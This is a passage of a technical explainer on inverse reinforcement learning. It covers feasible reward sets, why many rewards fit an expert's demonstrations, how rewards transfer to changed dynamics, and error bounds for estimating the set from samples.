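# Feasible reward sets and worst-case planning from expert demonstrations

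## Learning rewards from demonstrations, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a numerical score to each action in each situation. The agent, called the expert in the literature, may be a human driver, a laboratory mouse or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed using IRL to acquire a skill from a teacher's example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

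Usually, infinitely many reward functions explain an expert's demonstrations equally well, and two of them can lead to quite different behaviour in a new environment. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits the demonstrations. Worst-case planning looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that performs acceptably in a new environment whichever reward function in that set is the true one.

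### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a driver going home from work can take the ring road or the high street at the last big junction. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as being at that junction. An *action* is a choice available in a state, such as turning onto the ring road. The *dynamics* p(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A driver who turns onto the ring road finds it clear on 80% of evenings and blocked on 20%. The *reward* r(s,a) scores each action in each state. For this driver it is minus the number of minutes a stretch of road takes, so −10 for a clear ring road, −30 for a blocked one and −18 for the high street.

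An MDP also needs a rule for how far ahead rewards count. Some authors fix a *horizon* H, the number of steps after which the process stops. Others let the process run forever and apply a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The drive has a horizon of two steps, choosing a road and driving along it. We call an MDP without its reward an *environment*.

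A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. "Always take the ring road" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the junction. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, discounted if the problem has a discount factor. Always taking the ring road has a return of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −14, while taking the high street has a return of −18. The *value* V(s) is the return from state s onwards. For the ring-road driver, it is −14 at the junction and −30 once she has found the road blocked. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

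The action value Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. A star marks values under an optimal policy. The *deviation cost* c(s,a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) is the value lost by taking a instead of an optimal action. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for the rest. For the high street it is −14 − (−18), or four minutes. Most papers use its negative, the advantage.

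One more definition does a great deal of work in the mathematics. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. With a finite horizon, there is one such distribution for each step. At the second step, the ring-road driver is on a clear ring road on 80% of evenings, on a blocked one on 20%, and never on the high street. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding the results gives −14 again. In the discounted case, the return is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) divided by 1 − γ. In both cases, the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

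Occupancy measures also satisfy balance equations, in which the weight on a state equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the weight that flows into it under the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses these equations to write the search for an optimal policy as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers handle such problems well.

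### From behaviour back to reward

An IRL problem consists of an environment and an expert's policy in it. A solution is a reward function that accounts for the policy. In the textbook version the learner knows the whole policy, but in practice it must estimate the policy, and often the dynamics too, from a finite set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

A learner that will act in the same environment as the expert hardly needs a reward, because it can copy the expert's policy (behavioural cloning). A reward is useful when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a blocked ring road from 20% to 60%, changing the dynamics from p to p′. The ring road now takes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 minutes on average, against 18 for the high street. A clone of the old policy keeps taking the ring road and loses four minutes an evening, whereas a learner that has the reward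 (minus the travel time in minutes) can replan and take the high street.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) presents transfer as the main advantage of IRL over cloning. A reward represents the task, so it can be used in a new environment, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the environment it came from. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) mentions a common case in which demonstrations are easy to collect in a simulator but the system has to work in the real world, perhaps under extra constraints. Asking the expert to write down the reward often doesn't work as a substitute for demonstrations. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) remarks, from general experience rather than an experiment,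 that people are uncomfortable describing their intent and much more at ease showing what they believe to be right.

### Why the answer is not unique

If the expert is optimal, two lines of arithmetic show that its reward cannot be the only one that fits:

- If r(s,a) = 0 everywhere, every policy has return 0, so every policy is optimal.
- If r(s,a) = k everywhere, every policy has return k/(1 − γ), or kH with a finite horizon, so again every policy is optimal.

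Both rewards are consistent with anything the expert does. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three sources of ambiguity: constant rewards, the choice of units, and a shortage of evidence. They prove that changing the units, by multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, scoring four states 1, 2, 3, 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 gives the same optimal policies. The scale does matter when a planner compares losses across different rewards, because doubling a reward doubles every loss under it. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, using non-negative rewards that sum to one.

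No amount of observation can rule out the zero reward either. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like an expert with strong preferences, so a method that always recognised indifference would sometimes mistake such an expert for an indifferent agent. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it identifies every non-constant reward up to units, and allow any output when the true reward is constant.

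The shortage of evidence is more serious, because it affects what the learner should do. A second driver might not mind delay but find the high street tiring. She scores the ring road −14 whether it is clear or blocked, and the high street −18. Before the roadworks she makes the same choice as the driver who counts minutes, and by the same margin of four. The learner cannot tell the two drivers apart from records of those earlier evenings, however many it has, but after the roadworks the first driver should switch to the high street and the second should stay on the ring road.

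### Three models of behaviour

The argument from constant rewards relied on the assumption that the expert acts optimally. This is one *model of behaviour*, an assumed link between the expert's reward and its policy. Every IRL method needs such a model to infer the reward from the policy, and three are in common use.

Under *exact optimality*, which Ng and Russell assumed, the expert's policy attains the highest possible return, so the expert never takes an action with a positive deviation cost in the states it reaches. Metelli and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper that seeing an expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the alternatives are. For example, if a driver takes the ring road every evening, an observer can't tell whether the high street would take four minutes longer or forty.

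The *entropy-regularised* model assumes that the expert maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is a constant λ times the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of its choice of action. Such an expert favours better actions but takes every action sometimes. Inference under this assumption is usually called maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

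In the *softmax* model, used in Bayesian IRL, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/β), where β sets the amount of noise. Each unit by which an action's Q\* falls below the best action's makes it less likely by the same factor. If β is four minutes, the driver is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times as likely to take the high street as the ring road, and so takes it on about 27% of evenings.

The entropy-regularised and softmax models are the same for a single choice but differ over a sequence of choices. The softmax expert rates each action as if it will act perfectly afterwards, although it will not. The entropy-regularised expert also counts its future entropy bonuses, so it favours states with many good options. A final junction with n equally good exits is worth λ ln n more to it than a junction with only one such exit.

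Noise in the expert's choices helps the learner. A constant reward no longer explains every behavior, because under either noisy model it predicts an expert who picks actions uniformly at random. An observer who knows β can also work out from the frequencies how much worse the other action is: a split of 73 to 27 at β = 4 implies a difference of four minutes. But the reward remains ambiguous. Metelli and colleagues cite an earlier result that a softmax policy determines the action values only up to scale and a separate shift in each state, and Lazzati and Metelli stress that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not yield a unique reward under any of the three models. For example, the two drivers have the same action values at the junction, so they choose the ring road with the same frequency under each model.

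Choosing among these models means making a substantive assumption about the expert, which is risky when the expert is human. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, note that people have bounded rationality and may not perform the task optimally. Some authors therefore assume only that the expert's return is within a known amount of the optimum. If the model is wrong, the rewards that fit it may not include the true reward, and a policy that guards against every fitting reward can still fail under the true one.

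### Pick one, gather more data, or keep the set

Most IRL algorithms use a tie-breaking rule to pick one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell used linear programming to find the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Later researchers used maximum margin, maximum entropy and several other criteria. Lazzati and Metelli call such algorithms "best-case" methods because transfer to a new environment succeeds when the selected reward happens to be the expert's, and they cite empirical studies in which the resulting policies often failed to generalise.

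A more direct remedy is to gather data until only one reward fits, up to units. Amin and Singh let an experimenter watch the same agent in several environments, and proved that a small (logarithmic) number of experiments is enough if the experimenter can choose the dynamics freely. Other researchers have added demonstrations from more experts, or other kinds of human feedback. This is clearly the better course when such data exist, but often a learner has only the original demonstrations and still has to act.

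The remaining option is to keep every reward that fits, which Metelli and colleagues (2023) describe as postponing the selection of a reward. A set of rewards does not by itself determine a policy, so the learner needs a further criterion, such as the worst case or an average, to choose one.

Ng and Russell described the feasible reward set in 2000, before it had that name. They first used linear inequalities to characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then turned to heuristics for picking one. In 2016, Amin and Singh gave the set a symbol, restricted it to rewards within fixed limits, and observed that it is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Each new experiment adds constraints, so the rewards consistent with several experiments form the intersection of their sets.

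In 2021 Metelli and colleagues set out to estimate the set itself, which they named the "feasible reward set". They gave an explicit formula that generates its members, whereas the condition from 2000 only tests a candidate reward. They also studied how errors in the estimated dynamics and policy affect the set, which they could do without choosing a tie-breaking rule. Lazzati and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with introducing the notion, but Metelli and colleagues attribute the set to Ng and Russell in their slides for that paper. The attributions are compatible if one separates the set, which dates from 2000, from the explicit formula and the work on estimating the set, which date from 2021.

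The feasible set has since become the common framework for theoretical work on IRL, and its uses have widened. Kim and colleagues build a feasible set for each of several imperfect demonstrators, intersect these sets, and test the method on small grid worlds and on fine-tuning large language models. The theory is strongest in environments with few states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without additional assumptions, no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large or continuous, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features.

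## The feasible reward set, and why its members disagree in a new environment

Suppose an expert follows the policy π_E in an environment with dynamics p. If the expert is optimal, a reward is feasible (a member of the feasible reward set) when no policy earns a higher return under it than π_E. The deviation cost c(s,a) must then be zero for every action a that the expert takes in state s.

Metelli and colleagues use this definition in their 2023 paper. They assume that the learner can query the expert in every state and limit rewards to values between −1 and 1. They point out that the set depends on which actions the expert takes, not how often it takes them. An optimal expert that splits its choices evenly between two actions has the same feasible set as one that splits them 90 to 10, because the two actions must be equally good in both cases.

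### The two-exit example

A three-state environment can show what the set looks like. From the start state, action 1 always leads to state L and action 2 always leads to state R. Both L and R are absorbing, so the agent stays there forever and has no further choices. Action 1 has reward x₁ and action 2 has reward x₂. Every later step gives reward l in L or r in R. (A bare r means this number, while r(s,a) is the reward function.) The discount γ is 0.9.

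A reward of l at every step after the first adds up to 0.9l + 0.81l + 0.729l + … = 9l. Action 1 is therefore worth x₁ + 9l, and action 2 is worth x₂ + 9r. If an optimal expert takes action 1, the feasible rewards are exactly those with

x₁ + 9l ≥ x₂ + 9r.

This is a single inequality on four unknown numbers, and rewards that reflect very different motives satisfy it. The expert may like action 1 for its own sake (x₁ = 1 and the rest zero). It may want to be in L (l = 1 and the rest zero) or to stay out of R (r = −1 and the rest zero), or it may be indifferent (all four zero).

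### A formula for every feasible reward

The formula that generates all the feasible rewards takes only a few lines to derive. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V\*(s′).

Substituting this into the deviation cost, c(s,a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = V\*(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) − c(s,a).

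Every reward function satisfies this equation with its own optimal values and costs. If the reward is feasible, the costs are zero on the expert's actions.

The converse also holds. Pick any number V(s) for each state. Pick any costs c(s,a) ≥ 0 that are zero on the expert's actions, and define

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − c(s,a).

Moving the sum to the left-hand side gives r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) = V(s) − c(s,a). The right-hand side never exceeds V(s), and it equals V(s) when a is the expert's action. So V(s) is the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted next value. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and in a discounted problem only the optimal value function solves it. Under this reward, therefore, the arbitrary numbers V are the optimal values, c(s,a) is the value lost by taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and the expert is optimal.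 The feasible set consists of exactly the rewards of this form.

In the two-exit example, the formula gives x₁ = V(start) − 0.9V(L), x₂ = V(start) − 0.9V(R) − c, l = 0.1V(L) and r = 0.1V(R), where c is the value lost by taking action 2. Solving for c gives c = (x₁ + 9l) − (x₂ + 9r), so c ≥ 0 is the inequality found above.

V can be arbitrary because the part of the reward that contains it, V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′), has no effect on which policies are optimal. This part is called the shaping term. In effect the agent pays γV(s′) for entering a state s′ and gets V(s′) back one step later, when the discount makes the two amounts equal. Over a whole trajectory the payments cancel in pairs:

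V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + γ²V(s₂) − … = V(s₀).

Every policy that starts in s₀ collects the same V(s₀), so the shaping term raises or lowers all returns by the same amount.

With a finite horizon, V and c may differ from step to step, and V is zero after the last step. Metelli and colleagues note that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the magnitude of V at any step is at most the number of steps remaining. In the discounted case, the bound is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. If rewards are not bounded, the feasible set is unbounded too, because scaling a reward up leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

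The formula also shows how little an optimal expert reveals. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. The values V contribute S free numbers. If the expert takes one action in each state, the formula has another S(A − 1) numbers for how much value each other action loses. The total is S×A, the number of entries in the reward function. Watching such an expert therefore never fixes any combination of rewards exactly. It only rules out rewards under which another action would be better than the expert's, just as the inequality in the two-exit example rules out half of a four-dimensional space.

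### Experts that choose with noise

A softmax expert's action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/β), so a learner that knows β can read the deviation costs off the frequencies. The most frequent action in a state is optimal and has the value V\*(s), and comparing any other action with it gives

c(s,a) = β ln( max π_E(·|s) / π_E(a|s) ).

Here max π_E(·|s) is the probability of the most frequent action. The feasible rewards are then

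r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) + β ln( π_E(a|s) / max π_E(·|s) ).

For the entropy-regularised expert, the relevant values are "soft" values, which include its future entropy bonuses. Its policy satisfies π_E(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with Q and V now soft. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ ln π_E(a|s), and the same substitution as before yields

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) + λ ln π_E(a|s).

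The driver in the earlier example takes the ring road on 73% of evenings and the high street on 27%, with β or λ equal to four minutes. Under the softmax model, the last term is 0 for the ring road and about −4 for the high street. Under the entropy-regularised model, it is about −1.3 for the ring road and −5.2 for the high street. The difference between the roads is about four minutes under both models.

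In both formulas the observed policy fixes the last term, and only V remains free. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the feasible set has S dimensions for either noisy expert, against S×A for an optimal one. In the two-exit example, an expert that takes action 1 on 73% of runs with β = 1 replaces the inequality by the equation

(x₁ + 9l) − (x₂ + 9r) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

Four unknowns and one equation leave three free dimensions, one for each state.

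This remaining freedom does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all the feasible rewards for a softmax or entropy-regularised expert rank every policy in the same order in the original environment. The agreement is weaker for an optimal expert. If the learner knows every optimal action in each state, all feasible rewards have the same optimal policies, but except in trivial cases they may rank the other policies differently. If the expert shows only one of several tied actions, the learner can't be sure it knows all the optimal policies.

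### States the expert does not visit

So far the learner has known what the expert does in every state, but real demonstrations cover only the states the expert reaches from its starting point. Lazzati and Metelli show that an expert is optimal from its start state exactly when its action is optimal in each state it visits with positive probability. The feasible set therefore does not restrict which action is best in other states. In the formula, every state must still have at least one action with zero cost, since some action has to be best, but the learner does not know which one it is in states the expert never visits.

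The expert's behavior still constrains the rewards in states it never visits. In the two-exit example, an expert that takes action 1 never visits R, but the inequality limits r because the expert would have gone to R if r were too high. Now suppose R offered two actions, one with reward r at every step and the other with reward r̃. The expert's choice at the start would then show only that 9 times the larger of the two is at most x₁ + 9l − x₂, not which of them is larger.

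Noisy experts, by contrast, take every action some of the time, so they miss only the states that no policy can reach from the start. Rewards in those states are arbitrary, and each such state adds A free numbers to the set instead of one.

### What a change of dynamics does to the set

The learner now has to act in an environment with different dynamics p′. Take any feasible reward, written in the form derived above:

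r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − c(s,a).

The shaping term in this reward uses the old dynamics, and its payments cancel only when the next states follow p. Under p′, the expression that cancels is V(s) − γ Σ p′(s′|s,a)V(s′). Subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimal policies under p′ unchanged, and what remains is

γ Σ (p′(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)) V(s′) − c(s,a).

Where the dynamics have not changed, the sum is zero and only the penalty for deviating from the expert is left. Where they have changed, the reward also depends on V, and an action gains or loses according to whether the change sends the agent to states with higher or lower V. The demonstrations did not constrain V, because it had no effect on the expert's choices under p, but it does affect which actions are preferred in the new environment.

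We can apply the formula to the two drivers from the previous section, with γ = 1 because the drive has no discount. For both drivers, the high street had a deviation cost of four minutes, and the roadworks shift a probability of 0.4 from a clear ring road to a blocked one. The driver who counts minutes has V = −10 on a clear ring road and −30 on a blocked one, so the sum is (−0.4)(−10) + (0.4)(−30) = −8. The ring road now scores −8 and the high street −4, so she should switch to the high street. The driver who doesn't mind delay has V = −14 in both cases, so her sum is zero. The ring road scores 0 and the high street −4, so she should stay on the ring road.

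A more drastic change to the two-exit example is to swap the exits, so that action 1 leads to R and action 2 leads to L. The formula gives action 1 a remainder of 0.9(V(R) − V(L)) and action 2 a remainder of 0.9(V(L) − V(R)) − c. In terms of the original rewards, the value of action 1 minus that of action 2 is now

(x₁ − x₂) − 9(l − r),

whereas before the swap it was (x₁ − x₂) + 9(l − r). Suppose that all four rewards lie between −1 and 1. The new difference is largest when x₁ − x₂ is 2, its maximum, and l − r is as low as the expert's choice allows. The old inequality then requires l − r ≥ −2/9, and the new difference is 2 + 2 = 4. It is smallest when x₁ − x₂ = −2 and l − r = 2, which the inequality permits, and there it equals −2 − 18 = −20. The table gives these two extremes along with two simpler rewards from the feasible set.

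| x₁, x₂, l, r | What the expert wants | Action 1 minus action 2, original exits | Action 1 minus action 2, swapped exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | To take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | To be in L | 9 | −9 |
| 1, −1, −1/9, 1/9 | To take action 1, though R is slightly better than L | 0 | 4 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | To be in L and out of R, though action 1 is unpleasant | 16 | −20 |

All four rewards make action 1 optimal in the original environment. After the exits swap, two favour action 1 and two favour action 2. Action 1's advantage over action 2 then ranges from −20 to 4. This range is lopsided because an exit counts nine times as much as a single step, so a large original preference for action 1 must have come mostly from the exits and so reverses when they swap. A worst-case planner compares a possible loss of 20 from action 1 with a possible loss of 4 from action 2.

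A noisy expert narrows this range because the learner can infer the size of the expert's preference from its action frequencies, which it can't do from an optimal expert's choices. If action 1 was better by exactly 1 before the swap, the difference after it lies between −5 and 3, because the learner still can't tell how much of the preference came from the actions and how much from the exits. The learner can be sure which action is better after the swap only if the original preference for action 1 was more than 4. The immediate rewards can account for at most 2 units of that preference, so the exits must account for more than 2, and action 2 is better after the swap under every feasible reward within the limits. With β = 1, a preference of that size corresponds to an expert that takes action 1 on more than about 98% of runs.

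### States and features the expert never met

The learner already knew about the swapped exits, and the disagreement came entirely from the new ways of reaching them. A new environment can also contain states or features that the demonstrations give no information about. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems in its analysis of entropy-regularised experts. It measures how strongly the expert's policy responds to a small change in the reward. Some changes have no effect on the policy, so no number of demonstrations in the expert's environment can reveal them. These changes come either from shaping or from rewards in states that no policy can reach.

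Shaping causes disagreement only when the dynamics change, because the term γ Σ (p′ − p)V is otherwise zero, but disagreement about unmet states can arise even under the original dynamics. In the version of the two-exit example where R offers two actions, this happens if the agent starts in R, because the learner then has to choose between r and r̃ with no evidence about which is larger.

The two problems also require different data. Watching the expert start from R would show which of the two actions is better there. No demonstration under the original dynamics would determine V, whatever its start state, because the shaping term cancels along every trajectory. To determine V, the learner has to see the expert act under different dynamics.

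Features raise the same issue when the reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities, as Villin and colleagues assume. Suppose a driver's reward depends on minutes, fuel and tolls, and no road near her home charges a toll. Her choices there are consistent with any weight on tolls, including a positive one, so a learner planning her route through a region with toll roads has no evidence about how to weight them. Her choices can also fail to reveal the weight of a feature that is present. If every route home crosses the same toll bridge once, the toll lowers all returns equally, so it doesn't affect which route she takes. Her dislike of tolls affects her choice only when a route without the bridge opens.

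Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that no guarantee is possible when the two environments have very different reachable states. The learner's inferences about the new states then depend mostly on the built-in tendencies of its algorithm. The researchers also show that much smaller differences between the environments cause similar problems.

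### Skalse and Abate's transfer theorem

Skalse and Abate developed this observation into a general theorem. They let the reward R(s,a,s′) depend on the next state as well as on the state and the action. One can then also change the reward without changing behaviour by raising it for one possible next state and lowering it for another, as long as the expected reward of the action stays the same. They call this S′-redistribution. The two drivers differ in this way if each ring-road score is attached to the turn onto the ring road. One driver scores the turn −10 if the road proves clear and −30 if it proves blocked, and the other scores it −14 in both cases. The average is −14 for both drivers if the road is clear on 80% of evenings.

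The theorem assumes that the model of behaviour predicts the same policy for any two rewards that differ only by redistribution under the old dynamics, and that the new dynamics differ from the old ones for at least one state-action pair. Under these conditions, there are two rewards for which the model predicts identical behaviour in the old environment but whose optimal policies differ in the new one. The first condition holds for optimal, entropy-regularised and softmax experts, because their policies depend only on the expected reward of each action. The theorem therefore covers all the models of behaviour in common use, and it applies even when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

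The proof starts with a state and an action whose next-state probabilities have changed. The rewards for the possible next states are unknowns that must satisfy two linear equations. Their average under the old probabilities must equal the old expected reward, and their average under the new probabilities must equal a chosen target. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations have a solution for any target. A high enough target makes the action optimal in the new environment, and a low enough one makes it suboptimal. Neither choice affects the expert's behavior in the old environment.

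Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a grid on which the agent can move up, down, left or right. In the old environment the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right ends up one step to the right, to the upper right or to the lower right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. In the new environment every move goes where the agent intends. Consider two rewards on this grid:

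- The first gives 1 for any step that ends further right, −1 for any step that ends further left, and 0 for a step straight up or down.
- The second gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right. The signs are reversed for steps to the left, and a step straight up or down again gives 0.

On slippery ground, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards. For the second reward, this average is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so the two rewards are indistinguishable there. On firm ground the diagonal steps never happen, and the agent goes right under the first reward but left under the second.

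A companion theorem shows that the disagreement can be close to the maximum. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. For any behaviour the learner observes, the rewards that explain it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, even if the two environments are almost identical.

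Skalse and Abate prove matching results for a change in the discount factor, assuming only that shaping doesn't affect the modelled behaviour and that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. In the derivation for changed dynamics, replacing γ by γ′ and keeping p leaves a remainder of (γ′ − γ) Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) − c(s,a), so V again affects which actions are preferred. In their example, the agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Suppose V(s₁) = 100 and V is 0 at the other two states. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term subtracts 90 when the agent enters s₁ and adds 100 one step later. Discounted to the start, that 100 is worth 90, so the detour makes no difference. With γ′ = 0.95, it is worth 95, so the detour gains 5. If V(s₁) is −100 instead, the detour loses 5.

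The theorems prove that bad pairs of rewards exist, but not how much a learner should worry about them. They allow the reward to be any function. Skalse and Abate note that one can repeat the analysis over a smaller set of likely rewards, such as simple or sparse ones, and the conclusion may not apply to a learner with good grounds for that restriction. The strongest version also relies on rewards of unlimited size. Suppose the chance of a clear ring road falls only from 80% to 79%. To shift the expected reward of the ring road from 0 to 1, a redistribution has to score a clear road −20 and a blocked one +80. A change in probability ten times smaller would need scores about ten times larger.

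If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states, and the disagreement comes from the shaping term instead. The underlying ambiguity is the same. A shaping reward V(s) − γV(s′) that uses the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, because successive V terms cancel. It causes disagreement only when V(s′) is replaced by its average under the old dynamics, and that replacement is itself a redistribution.

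With rewards between −1 and 1, this disagreement shrinks along with the change in the dynamics. V is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, so the extra preference γ Σ (p′ − p)V for any action is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the absolute changes in its next-state probabilities. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9. If the new environment sends the agent to the wrong exit on 10% of runs, instead of swapping the exits completely, the value of action 1 minus that of action 2 lies between −0.4 and 16.4. Action 2 is still better under some feasible rewards, but a learner that copies the expert loses at most 0.4.

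A positive result for small changes is therefore possible. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies regularised experts, including entropy-regularised ones, and proves a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single expert to transfer to local changes in the dynamics. The two-exit example suggests why the noise helps. If the expert's frequencies show that action 1 was better by exactly 1, then with wrong exits on 10% of runs it is still better by 0.4 to 1.2 under every feasible reward within the limits.

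## Estimating the set when the learner can sample the environment

The formula for the feasible set uses the dynamics p and the actions the expert takes. A learner that knows neither has to estimate both from samples, and errors in these estimates lead to errors in the estimated set. The analysis is simplest when the learner has a *generative model*, which lets it choose any state, action and step and receive one random next state and one action sampled from the expert's policy in the chosen state. A simulator would provide this if the learner could also query the expert.

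Metelli and colleagues (2023) study this setting for problems with a finite horizon H and rewards between −1 and 1. The learner estimates the dynamics p̂ from how frequently each next state follows each action, then puts p̂ and the expert's observed actions into the formula. The estimated set contains every reward that would be feasible if these estimates were exact.

### The distance between two sets

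To say how good the estimate is, we need a distance between sets of rewards. The distance d(r, r̂) between two single rewards is their largest difference in any state, action and step. The *Hausdorff distance* extends this to a true set R and an estimated set R̂:

max { sup over r in R of inf over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ in R̂ of inf over r in R of d(r, r̂) }.

The first term is the largest distance from any reward in the true set to the nearest reward in the estimated set. The second is the largest distance from any reward in the estimated set to the nearest reward in the true set. If the estimate contained only the zero reward, the second term would be zero, because the zero reward is feasible for every optimal expert, but the estimate would miss every other reward that could explain the expert's behavior. If it contained every possible reward, the first term would be zero but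 the estimate would be useless. Both errors matter in worst-case planning, because a missing reward leaves the planner unprotected and a spurious one makes it too cautious.

The rewards must be limited, because otherwise the Hausdorff distance between two feasible sets would be either zero or infinite. If a feasible reward is 0.1 away from the nearest member of the estimated set, multiplying that reward by 1,000 gives another feasible reward that is 100 away. Limits of −1 and 1 keep the Hausdorff distance from exceeding 1, because both sets contain the zero reward and no reward is further than 1 from zero.

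Random samples are sometimes misleading, so no learner can guarantee a small distance every time. Metelli and colleagues require the distance to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every environment and expert. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, in at least 95% of runs every reward in the true set must have a counterpart within 0.1 in the estimated set, and vice versa.

This guarantee also limits errors in returns. If two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, the return of any policy differs by at most Hε between them. A policy that is optimal for one is therefore at most 2Hε below optimal under the other. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is up to 4 on a scale from −20 to 20. The same bound holds under new dynamics p′ if the learner knows them, because it depends only on ε and H.

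### How errors move the set

Small errors in p̂ should move the set only slightly, or no amount of data would give a guarantee. The formula shows why they do. Take a feasible reward, keep its values V and deviation costs c, and replace p by p̂. The result is feasible under the estimated dynamics, and it differs from the original reward by

Σ (p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′).

For example, suppose the learner estimates that the ring road is clear on 78% of evenings, when the true figure is 80%. For the driver who counts minutes, the expected value after turning onto the ring road falls from −14 to −14.4. Raising the reward for the turn itself from zero to 0.4 brings the total back to −14, so the ring road is still four minutes better than the high street. An error of two percentage points therefore changes one entry of the reward by 0.4 minutes.

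If the adjusted reward falls slightly outside the limits, dividing it by a constant brings it back without changing the optimal policies. For each state, action and step h, let the error be the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes that action. Let ρ be the largest value of this error multiplied by H − h + 1, the number of steps remaining. Metelli and colleagues prove that the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With H = 20, a total probability error of 0.01 at the first step gives ρ = 0.2 and a bound of one third. Early steps need the most accurate estimates because more reward can follow them.

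Mistakes about the expert's actions are much more damaging. A single mistake makes ρ, and therefore the bound, at least 1, so the bound is uninformative. A better proof couldn't avoid this, because the error can actually be that large. Suppose an expert sometimes takes each of two actions in a one-step problem, so their rewards must be equal, but the learner has seen only the first action. The learner then accepts a reward of 1 for the first action and −1 for the second, which is at distance 1 from the nearest feasible reward.

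If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, one observation shows which action it is. But if the expert takes an action only 1% of the time, the learner needs about 300 observations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Restrictions that make the set jump

Researchers often restrict the form of the reward to reduce ambiguity. Metelli and colleagues find that under each of three common restrictions, a tiny error in the dynamics can greatly change the feasible reward set.

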